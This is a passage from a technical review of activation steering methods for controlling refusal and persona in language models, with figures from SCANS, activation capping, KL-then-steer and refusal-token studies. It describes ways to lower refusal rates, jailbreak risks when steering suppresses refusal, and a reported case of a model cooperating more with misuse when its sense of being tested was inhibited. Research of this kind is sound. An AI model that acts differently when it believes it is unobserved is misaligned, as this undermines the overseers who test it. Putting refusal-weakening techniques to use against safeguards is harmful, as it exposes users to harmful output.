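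Lee and colleagues had a similar problem when they built conditions for narrower subjects. Reversing the comparison steers every prompt outside a subject, so the model answers only questions on that subject. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech differs more in meaning from the other subjects. The security developer would need a condition that separates defensive from offensive questions about the same malware, which are very close in meaning.

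### When the detector sets the direction

Cao, Yang and Zhao (2025), in *SCANS*, addressed over-refusal directly. Their method uses a difference-in-means refusal vector and steers the middle layers, but a detector decides whether to add the vector or subtract it:

h' = h + σαv, where σ is +1 for a prompt that looks harmful and −1 for any other

To classify a prompt, SCANS appends an agreeable opening such as "Sure" and records how the activation changes between the end of the prompt and the end of that opening. It compares this change with the average change for 64 harmful examples. If the cosine similarity between the two changes is below a threshold T, SCANS classifies the prompt as harmless.

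In Llama 2 7B Chat, refusal of the safe prompts in XSTest fell from 58.0% to 9.2%, while refusal of the unsafe ones fell only from 100% to 93.5%. On OKTest, a set of 300 safe questions that contain alarming words, refusal fell from 53.7% to 0.3%. Over-refusal also fell in the three other models, by smaller amounts.

SCANS preserved general ability less well. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.2% to 40.5%, a larger drop than the "within 5%" the paper gives for models of this size. The 13-billion-parameter version lost only 0.6 points. SCANS may do more damage than necessary because σ is never zero, so it steers the model in one direction or the other on every exam question. CAST, by contrast, applies no steering when its detector classifies a prompt as harmless.

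Cao and colleagues also varied the threshold and the steering strength separately. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 hardly mattered, since refusal of safe XSTest prompts stayed between 9.2% and 10.8%. Moving the threshold changed it a great deal:

| Threshold T | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 46.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% |
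| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% |

A short formula explains why. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of the safe prompts, then

over-refusal = f × (refusal rate after adding v) + (1 − f) × (refusal rate after subtracting v)

Strong steering brings the first refusal rate close to 100% and the second close to zero, so over-refusal roughly equals f. When the detector wrongly flags a safe prompt, a higher α makes the model more likely to refuse it. At T = 0.60, the model refused more safe prompts than it did without steering.

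The value of 0.75 was chosen using the same benchmarks as the main results, so the balance may be worse on new prompts. Missing a harmful prompt is also worse in SCANS than in CAST, because SCANS then subtracts the refusal vector and weakens the model's own tendency to refuse, while CAST leaves that tendency in place. Jailbreaks that make a harmful request resemble a harmless one are the obvious danger, given Goyal and Daumé's findings on robustness.

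### A direction for each kind of refusal

SCANS sorts prompts into harmful and harmless, but models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) use one vector for safety concerns and one for each of the four kinds of unfulfillable request that Joad and colleagues studied. They worked with a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to begin every response with a special token. One token marks an answer, and five others each mark a kind of refusal.

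To compute the vectors, the researchers appended the matching token to each training prompt and recorded the activation there. They averaged these activations for each kind of refusal and subtracted the average for prompts followed by the answer token. They then kept only the largest entries of each vector, hoping that steering toward one kind of refusal would not affect the others.

For each new prompt, a linear classifier estimates whether the model should refuse, and this estimate sets the sign of α. The model's most probable refusal token determines which of the five vectors to use. On average, over-refusal fell by 13.7% and refusal of harmful prompts rose by 14.2%. A single trained vector that combines the five directions did nearly as well on harmful prompts, with a rise of 12.9%, but reduced over-refusal by only 8.9%.

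The improvement in both figures with separate directions is consistent with the evidence that many refusal directions have much the same effect. The same classifier sets the sign for all five categories, which determines which prompts are pushed toward refusal and which are pushed away. With a good classifier, five interchangeable vectors could produce the same improvement. The combined vector's strong result on harmful prompts also fits this explanation.

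The five vectors may still control what kind of refusal the user gets, since the vectors that Joad and colleagues added mostly changed the stated reason for refusing. A direct test would keep the classifier and swap the vectors between categories. If refusal rates stayed the same and only the reasons changed, refusal would still be a single decision that the model can express in several ways.

The distinct directions in this model are also unsurprising, because it was fine-tuned to treat the categories differently. The researchers read the activations at the category tokens, so part of the difference between two vectors must come from the difference between the two tokens. An ordinary chat model may not separate its reasons for refusing as clearly.

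### Strength that varies from token to token

CAST and SCANS both make an all-or-nothing choice. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a gate g between 0 and 1, which their method computes for each token at each steered layer. For a vector that the program adds, the rule is

h' = h + gαv

The gate is a logistic classifier's estimate of the probability that an activation comes from unwanted text. The researchers train the classifier on examples of the behaviour they want to remove and on neutral text that steering should leave alone. Steering multiplies the vector v by α and the gate, then adds the result to the activation. With v = (3, 0) and α = 1, the activation (1.2, 0.7) becomes (1.5, 0.7) if the gate is 0.1 and (3.9, 0.7) if it is 0.9.

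The gate can also correct itself to some extent. If steering at an early layer has already moved an activation away from the unwanted examples, the classifiers at later layers give it a lower gate value, so those layers steer it less.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report a better balance between reducing toxic language and preserving performance than CAST achieved. Their gate still depends on a classifier, but the classifier's mistakes have less abrupt effects. When a layer's classifier can't tell the two groups apart, its output stays near 0.5, so every token gets about half the full push, which is ordinary steering at a lower strength. The researchers suggest skipping layers where the classifier's accuracy is too low.

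The classifier can also make errors because it learns from the average activation of a whole text but has to classify single tokens. The researchers used averages because nobody has labelled which tokens make a text toxic. Averaging should make the classifier more stable, but it is unclear how well the gate picks out the right tokens.

They also describe an earlier method, MERA, which scales the push to an activation's distance from the boundary between wanted and unwanted examples. As in activation capping, the activation's position determines how far steering moves it.

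### Capping an activation

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduces activation capping to keep a chat model in its usual persona. The assistant axis is a direction that separates the model's default assistant from other characters it can play. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, where they sometimes encouraged delusions or social isolation.

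The capping rule sets a floor τ for the component along the axis:

h' = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If the component h·v is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If it is below τ, the subtraction raises it to exactly τ. Replacing "min" with "max" keeps the component from exceeding τ instead.

In the two-dimensional example, scaling the steering vector (3, 0) to length 1 gives (1, 0). With a ceiling of 2.5 along this direction, the activation (4.0, 0.7) exceeds the limit by 1.5 and becomes (2.5, 0.7), while (1.2, 0.7) is under the limit and does not change. The table compares this ceiling with a constant push of −1.5 and with a floor of 1.

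| Activation | Constant push of −1.5 | Ceiling of 2.5 | Floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.0, 0.7) | (2.5, 0.7) | (2.5, 0.7) | (4.0, 0.7) |
| (1.2, 0.7) | (−0.3, 0.7) | (1.2, 0.7) | (1.2, 0.7) |
| (−0.5, 0.7) | (−2.0, 0.7) | (−0.5, 0.7) | (1.0, 0.7) |

The constant push and the cap have the same effect on the first activation, but the push also moves the two activations that were already within the limit. A cap needs no separate detector because it measures the same component that it limits.

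The researchers capped Qwen 3 32B at layers 46 to 53 of 64 and Llama 3.3 70B at layers 56 to 71 of 80, at every token. Capping a single layer had too little effect. They set the floor by trying four percentiles of the components they had recorded while the models answered as the assistant or in other roles. The 25th percentile best balanced safety and ability.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that ask a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so capping may work less well on new prompts. The unsteered models responded harmfully to most of the prompts, so many would still produce harmful responses even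 with capping.

In one replayed conversation, a user became convinced they had discovered a conscious AI, and Qwen without the cap endorsed the belief even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. With the cap, Qwen hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, the capped model still role-played a broker who trades on inside information, but it refused the unethical requests or redirected them.

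How often a cap acts depends on where its limit is set. *The Assistant Axis* reports that the 25th percentile, which it uses as the floor, is close to the average for the default assistant. If ordinary responses vary around that average, many of them also fall below the floor and get a small push.

A cap suits the developer's problem less well. Suppose again that the model refuses any request with a simple refusal score above 4, and that the cap applies to that score.

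| Request | Unsteered | Subtract 2 | Ceiling of 4.5 | Ceiling of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 5, refuses | 3, answers | 4.5, refuses | 3.5, answers |
| Openly harmful | 9, refuses | 7, refuses | 4.5, refuses | 3.5, answers |

A cap on refusal scores lowers the highest scores most, and those belong to the requests that the developer most wants the assistant to refuse. A cap set above the refusal threshold changes no decisions, while one set below it stops the model from ever refusing. Real models combine many components, so the change would be less sharp. Still, a cap is better suited to keeping a disposition within its normal range than to moving it to a new level.

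### A floor that fits only English

The normal range can also differ between groups of users. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. English was the only language in which the model's default state was above the floor set in English.

An English floor would therefore raise the average default activation in all 30 other languages, most of all in those with the least text on the web. For speakers of those languages, the cap would steer the model constantly instead of only when needed. The direction is also less accurate for them. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, compared with 0.97 between two separate runs in English.

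Yoo and colleagues measured positions along the axis but did not test how a capped model behaves, so the push could be harmless or even useful. Models tend to be less safe in these languages, and ordinary steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful responses across the nine languages they tested. With strong steering, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own, so correcting the floor is probably more urgent than correcting the axis. A developer can measure the floor again for each language her users write in.

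### Turning an activation without lengthening it

A cap limits one component of an activation, while rotation keeps the activation's total length fixed. A rotation method turns h toward or away from the steering direction:

h' = |h| × (cos θ × v + sin θ × w)

Here |h| is the length of h, θ is the final angle between h' and v, and w is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to v. Both v and w have length 1.

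Suppose an activation h = (3, 4) has length 5 and v = (1, 0). Adding 3v to h gives (6, 4), which has length 7.2. Rotating h toward v, from 53 to 37 degrees, gives (4, 3), which still has length 5. Because the length stays the same, the outputs that later layers add keep their usual size relative to the activation.

Rotation keeps the length fixed by shrinking everything except the part along v, which is why the second entry fell from 4 to 3. At θ = 0 only the steering direction is left, so extreme rotation would destroy the information about the prompt, just as extreme addition does. Setting the same final angle for every prompt also removes the original differences in how strongly prompts pointed along v. Unless the developer adds a condition, rotation applies to every prompt, so it still steers requests that were already fine.

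### Training a model to tolerate steering

Since any detector will flag some harmless prompts, it would help if steering those prompts did little damage. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried to achieve this with a method called KL-then-steer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat by repeating three steps:

1. Build a steering vector by contrasting sentences about a bad concept, such as crime, with sentences about a harmless one, such as tennis, and choose its strength and sign at random.
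2. Add the vector while the model processes an ordinary question.
3. Adjust the weights so that the steered model's next-token probabilities move closer to those of the original, unsteered model.

Step 3 minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Some training batches contain no steering, so that the model also keeps its normal behaviour when it isn't steered.

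In principle, this training could teach a model to ignore steering completely. Steering still worked on jailbreak prompts, which the researchers attribute to training mostly on ordinary questions that don't resemble jailbreaks. The method therefore depends on the model not learning to resist steering on prompts where it is needed. A harmful request in plain language looks more like the training questions, so steering might affect it less.

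The next table gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 grades the model's answers out of 10. In this paper, negative strengths steer toward caution.

| Steering strength | Original model | After KL-then-steer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 |

At −0.75, both models resisted the researchers' attacks equally well, so the training raised quality by half a point without reducing safety. That is only about a quarter of the 1.86 points that the original model lost under steering. At −0.5, where the loss was smaller, the training prevented most of it. The abstract also claims 44% fewer successful jailbreaks, but that figure is for a combination with separate safety fine-tuning, and the main results table shows a drop of only about a third for that combination.

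The tolerance also held when Stickland and colleagues steered the same model against sycophancy. They tested it on TruthfulQA questions in which the user suggests an answer. At a given steering strength, it picked the user's suggestion less often than the original model did and answered more questions correctly.

Another experiment steered only the prompts that a detector flagged. A simple classifier on the model's activations wrongly flagged 20% of the MT-Bench questions, while Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, flagged none. With Llama Guard 2 as the detector, the original model did about as well as the retrained model steered on every prompt. A good detector can therefore partly replace retraining a model to tolerate steering, and vice versa. However, running Llama Guard 2 alongside the original model roughly doubled the memory needed.

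*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) applies the same measure to the choice of vector and leaves the model's weights alone. Its method looks for a separate vector for each position in the answer, and together these vectors should maximise

expected reward − λ × KL divergence from the original model

The reward measures how well the answer shows the wanted behaviour. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the method penalises changes to the model's output, so raising it weakens steering wherever a change would add little reward. The exact penalty is hard to optimise because each steered token alters the text that follows, so the method uses an approximation.

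In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the MLP at the steered layer with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates what the MLP computes, and train only that part of the model. During training they steer the transcoder toward corrigibility, reward corrigible answers, and penalise any change in how the steered model responds to a set of harmful requests.

The protection carried over to harmful requests from three other datasets. Steering the original Gemma 3 4B toward corrigibility with contrastive activation addition roughly quadrupled its compliance with these requests. With the replacement, compliance stayed within about three points of the original model's unsteered level. The replacement also made the other two models much safer under this kind of steering.

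The next table gives the average probability of the corrigible answer, with and without contrastive activation addition.

| Model | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | Replacement, unsteered | Replacement, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1% | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 84.1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the replacement keeps steering effective, because the steered scores in the last column are close to or higher than those of the steered original models. But the replacement makes each model more corrigible before steering, and steering then adds only 1.0, 3.0 and 5.9 points, compared with 3.2, 6.4 and 8.3 in the original models. Part of the safety may therefore come from the vector having a weaker effect. Every steered result uses α = 2, so it is unclear whether a higher setting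 would restore the full effect on corrigibility and still leave refusal intact.

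## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Instead of steering, the developer could add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to an assistant before each conversation, or fine-tune the model on examples of the answers she wants. To find out which method works best, researchers have to test all three on the same model, and not every study does. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) steered and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B but prompted GPT-4, so any difference between prompting and the other two methods could come from the models.

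### An early result in favour of prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the tools on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features and used each method to work a concept into answers to everyday instructions. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean:

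combined score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so an answer that strongly expresses the concept but ignores the question gets a zero.

Prompting averaged 0.89, and LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, averaged 0.62. The best steering method, which learns its vector through training, reached 0.54. Steering with difference-in-means averaged 0.24, and steering with single sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.17. Prompting rose from about 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, perhaps because larger models are better at following instructions, while difference-in-means stayed at 0.24.

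Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that these results were unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, steering came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

### Counting more of the side effects

Steering can damage more than relevance and fluency, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built SteerScope, which compares 23 methods on 15 metrics. It uses the same two Gemma models and 500 concepts of the same kind. Two of the methods are prompts. One is a short instruction that another language model writes for each concept, and the other is a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense.

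One metric measures how clearly the concept appears, again on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, compliance with exact instructions, two kinds of social bias, how often the model answers harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones. The last three cover other languages and dependence on training data.

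Yang and colleagues combine the side effects by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the results. Suppose there are only three metrics. Relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on a 0-to-2 scale, a loss of 0.4 / 2 = 0.20. Accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, a loss of 0.05. Wrongful refusals fall from 10% to 6%, an improvement that counts as a loss of −0.04. The combined loss is (0.20 + 0.05 − 0.04) / 3 = 0.07.

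Every activation steering method that produced a stronger effect than the model-written prompt also had a higher composite. The strongest method, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR has a stronger effect than the prompt but more side effects, so neither is better on both measures. In these results, steering has no advantage for a developer who finds the prompt's effect strong enough.

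The composite depends on how much weight each metric gets. Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method had both a stronger effect and a lower composite than the prompt. When all sets of weights were equally likely, more than 99.8% of them yielded no such method for each model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, that share dropped to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

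An average over eleven metrics can also hide a serious failure. If steering made a model answer 30 more of every 100 harmful requests and changed nothing else, the composite would be only 0.30 / 11, or about 0.03. The security developer should look at the two refusal metrics separately.

### A steering method that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) introduced A-PSR in *Steer Like the LLM*. They first examined what a prompt does to a model's activations. They took a response that a model had written under a steering prompt, ran it through the model with and without that prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. With a sycophancy prompt, the difference was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering doesn't vary from token to token in this way.

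Like the gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, their method sets a separate strength for each token:

h' = h + α × λ(h) × v, where λ(h) = max(0, h·w + b)

Training sets the vector v, the list w and the number b. A token is not steered if h·w + b is negative. One version of the training adjusts these values so that the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible, and A-PSR does this at every layer. Researchers can also discard responses in which the prompt failed, so the method may work better than the prompt it imitates.

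The strongest steering method in SteerScope, A-PSR, is thus a learned copy of a prompt's effect with an adjustable strength. It also needs more data than a prompt. With 144 training examples per concept, A-PSR improved the combined score more than the model-written prompt did in both models (0.95 against 0.84, and 1.18 against 1.03). In a separate test with 24 examples, it improved the score less than the prompt did in both (0.63 against 0.79, and 0.91 against 1.06). Yang and colleagues kept the strength they had chosen with the full data, so retuning it might recover some of the loss.

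### Plain steering against a plain instruction

Most of the steering studies so far used difference-in-means, which did much worse than A-PSR. The next table compares A-PSR with other tools on 50 of the concepts, all suited to ordinary text. A-PSR's gains here differ from those in the main results because the set of concepts is different. Gains and losses are in points on the 0-to-2 scales.

| Method | 2B, gain in concept | 2B, loss of relevance | 9B, gain in concept | 9B, loss of relevance |
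|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 1.084 | 0.038 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 1.453 | 0.514 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.819 | 0.187 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 1.410 | 0.198 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.457 | 0.379 |

In the 2B model, difference-in-means steering had a third of the prompt's effect and reduced relevance more than twice as much, so it lost about seven times as much relevance per point of gain.

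The fixed prompt complicates the claim that steering reaches effects that prompting can't. In the 9B model, the fixed prompt had a slightly stronger effect than A-PSR, so prompting could achieve more than the model-written prompt did. A-PSR's effect was nearly as strong and it lost less than half as much relevance, but it also lost a little fluency, which the fixed prompt didn't. Changing a prompt's wording is also a rough way to adjust its strength.

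SteerScope may make difference-in-means look worse than it is. Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller one. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also tried layer 10 of the smaller model, where difference-in-means scored 0.30, compared with 0.18 at layer 20. A better layer would narrow the gap with prompting, but in AxBench the method was still far behind at layer 10.

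### Steering in other languages

Yang and colleagues built every intervention from English examples, then tested it on the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the results for the 2B model, with the four non-English languages averaged. The last two columns give the share of the English improvement in the combined score that remained in those languages.

| Method | Gain, English | Gain, others | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, others | Retained, 2B | Retained, 9B |
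|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% | 95% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% | 94% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% | 96% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% | 88% |

The concept appeared about as strongly in the other languages as in English, but steering reduced the quality of the answers more. With difference-in-means on the 2B model, the losses of relevance and fluency both more than doubled. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English for a fair comparison on that model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages. A developer who checked only whether the concept still appeared in Korean would miss most of the loss in quality.

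The 9B results are more encouraging for steering, since A-PSR retained as much as the prompt did. Two models are too few to show whether size explains the improvement.

### Topics and traits

These benchmarks provide little evidence about values, because most of their concepts are not values. The concepts come from automatic labels of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues describe as skewed toward particular tokens rather than abstractions. Mentioning a topic in answers to unrelated questions is an odd task and differs from being more cautious or less eager to agree.

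The automated judge is another weakness because its scores are noisy. Wu and colleagues had five people score 30 steered answers each, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.57, so the judge was about as good as a single human rater.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested targets closer to dispositions, including eight personality traits. Each target has three levels of detail. For example, the model should show autonomy at the broadest level, express it by making its own choices at the next, and use the term "self-authored" at the narrowest. The table gives personality scores out of 4, which combine the trait, relevance and fluency as in AxBench.

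| Model and level | Plain instruction | Instruction with three examples | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, broad | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, broad | 2.76 | 3.15 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad | 2.46 | 3.25 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, narrow | 3.17 | 3.47 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, narrow | 3.30 | 3.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow | 3.36 | 3.44 | 0.08 |

For broad traits, steering did as well as a plain instruction or slightly better. With three examples added to the prompt, prompting matched steering in Gemma and clearly beat it in the other two models. At the narrowest level, steering almost never worked, which makes sense because an average over many examples is a poor way to specify one exact phrase.

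The type of target probably explains much of the difference from AxBench, where difference-in-means performed far worse than prompting. Bas and Novak had also found that personality traits were the easiest behaviours to steer. The results on broad traits are more relevant to the security developer. They suggest that steering can compete with a simple instruction, but don't show that it beats a well-written prompt.

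### What a continuous setting offers

The best argument for steering is that it can be finely adjusted, rather than that it performs better on average. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* points out that steering strength can take any value, while prompts come in separate versions. The company, which sold access to feature steering, shows that average response length changes with how strongly it steers a model toward conciseness. It suggests that a business with ten customer groups could adjust a few features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts.

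A prompt can ask for a "short" or a "very short" answer, but there is no obvious wording halfway between them. Fine-tuning usually needs a new training run for each level of strength. With steering, the developer changes one number. Even if response length changes steadily with that number, refusal may change unevenly.

Prompts can also fail. The cyber defence competition showed that models can refuse even users who state their authorisation, and a user may persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte cite a claim that steering is more robust to such attacks, but Goyal and Daumé found that steering away from over-refusal made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which is a reason not to rely on that claim here.

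Limited access to a model may rule out steering, whatever its advantages. Anyone can prompt a model through its provider's interface, but steering requires access to the model's activations, which usually means running an open model.

### Refusal tokens

Developers who can train their own model have another way to get a continuous setting. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B that begins each response with a refuse token or a respond token and then continues accordingly. Alagharu and colleagues later steered this kind of model.

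The model assigns a probability to the refuse token, and the developer chooses a threshold T:

begin with the refuse token if its probability is greater than T

Raising T makes the model refuse less and lowering it makes the model refuse more, without further training. Changing T doesn't push the activations away from their usual values, so it avoids the degeneration that strong steering can cause.

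It still makes mistakes about what to refuse. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book, but with a high one it accepts the false premise and says Orwell wrote it in 1952.

Changing the threshold T, like adding a constant to every refusal score, keeps the requests in the same order. If the refuse token has a probability of 0.6 for a defender's question and 0.4 for an attacker's, no threshold lets the first through and stops the second. Only better training can reverse that order, and the experiments show how much the training examples matter. Jain and colleagues added about 10,000 refusals to ordinary chat data, then about 1,000 borderline examples, which are requests that deserve an answer but resemble ones the model should refuse.

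| Training | Unsafe requests refused | Borderline requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chat data only | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| With refusals | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| With refusals and borderline examples | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| With both, and the refuse token | 99.5% | 13.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the borderline examples cut wrongful refusals by nearly half without reducing refusal of unsafe requests. This is close to what the security developer wants, and it happened before anyone adjusted a threshold. However, the test requests came from the same collection as the training examples and didn't include jailbreaks.

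Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised wrongful refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. A version with five refuse tokens, one for each kind of refusal, allowed finer adjustment. Lowering the threshold only for questions that nobody can answer and for requests that treat the model as a person raised refusals in those categories from about 85% to 94% and 90%, respectively, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

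Finding a threshold takes little compute, because one pass through the model gives the token's probability and the developer doesn't have to generate and judge whole answers. But this probability predicts the refusal rate only roughly. Predicted and actual rates differed by 0.27 on average, or 0.23 after a simple correction. A judge also classified 46 of the 323 responses that began with the respond token as refusals, so even an extreme setting can leave some refusals in place.

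### Who uses steering

Companies' documented uses of steering are mostly tests and demonstrations. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes an experiment that inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse.

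Anthropic's account allows two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use, where it doesn't suspect a test, than ordinary tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the result is a side effect of steering, which weakened a useful ability along with the suspicion. The experiment alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Yalvaçer describes similar work on a later Anthropic model in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

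The finance company Ramp built a public playground called Steer, where people can steer Gemma 3 27B. According to ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering*, Ramp's engineers tested 1,280 combinations of settings to choose the layers and strengths, after an earlier attempt with Qwen 2.5 7B proved unstable. Steer demonstrates the technique and is not a control in any of Ramp's financial products, although ZenML calls it production-ready.

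Goodfire offered feature steering to outside developers, but by February 2026 it had deprecated both the demo and the API. A brief search found no documented product that lets developers or users set the strength of a value, or of refusal, through activation steering. Companies don't have to disclose such controls, so undocumented ones may exist.
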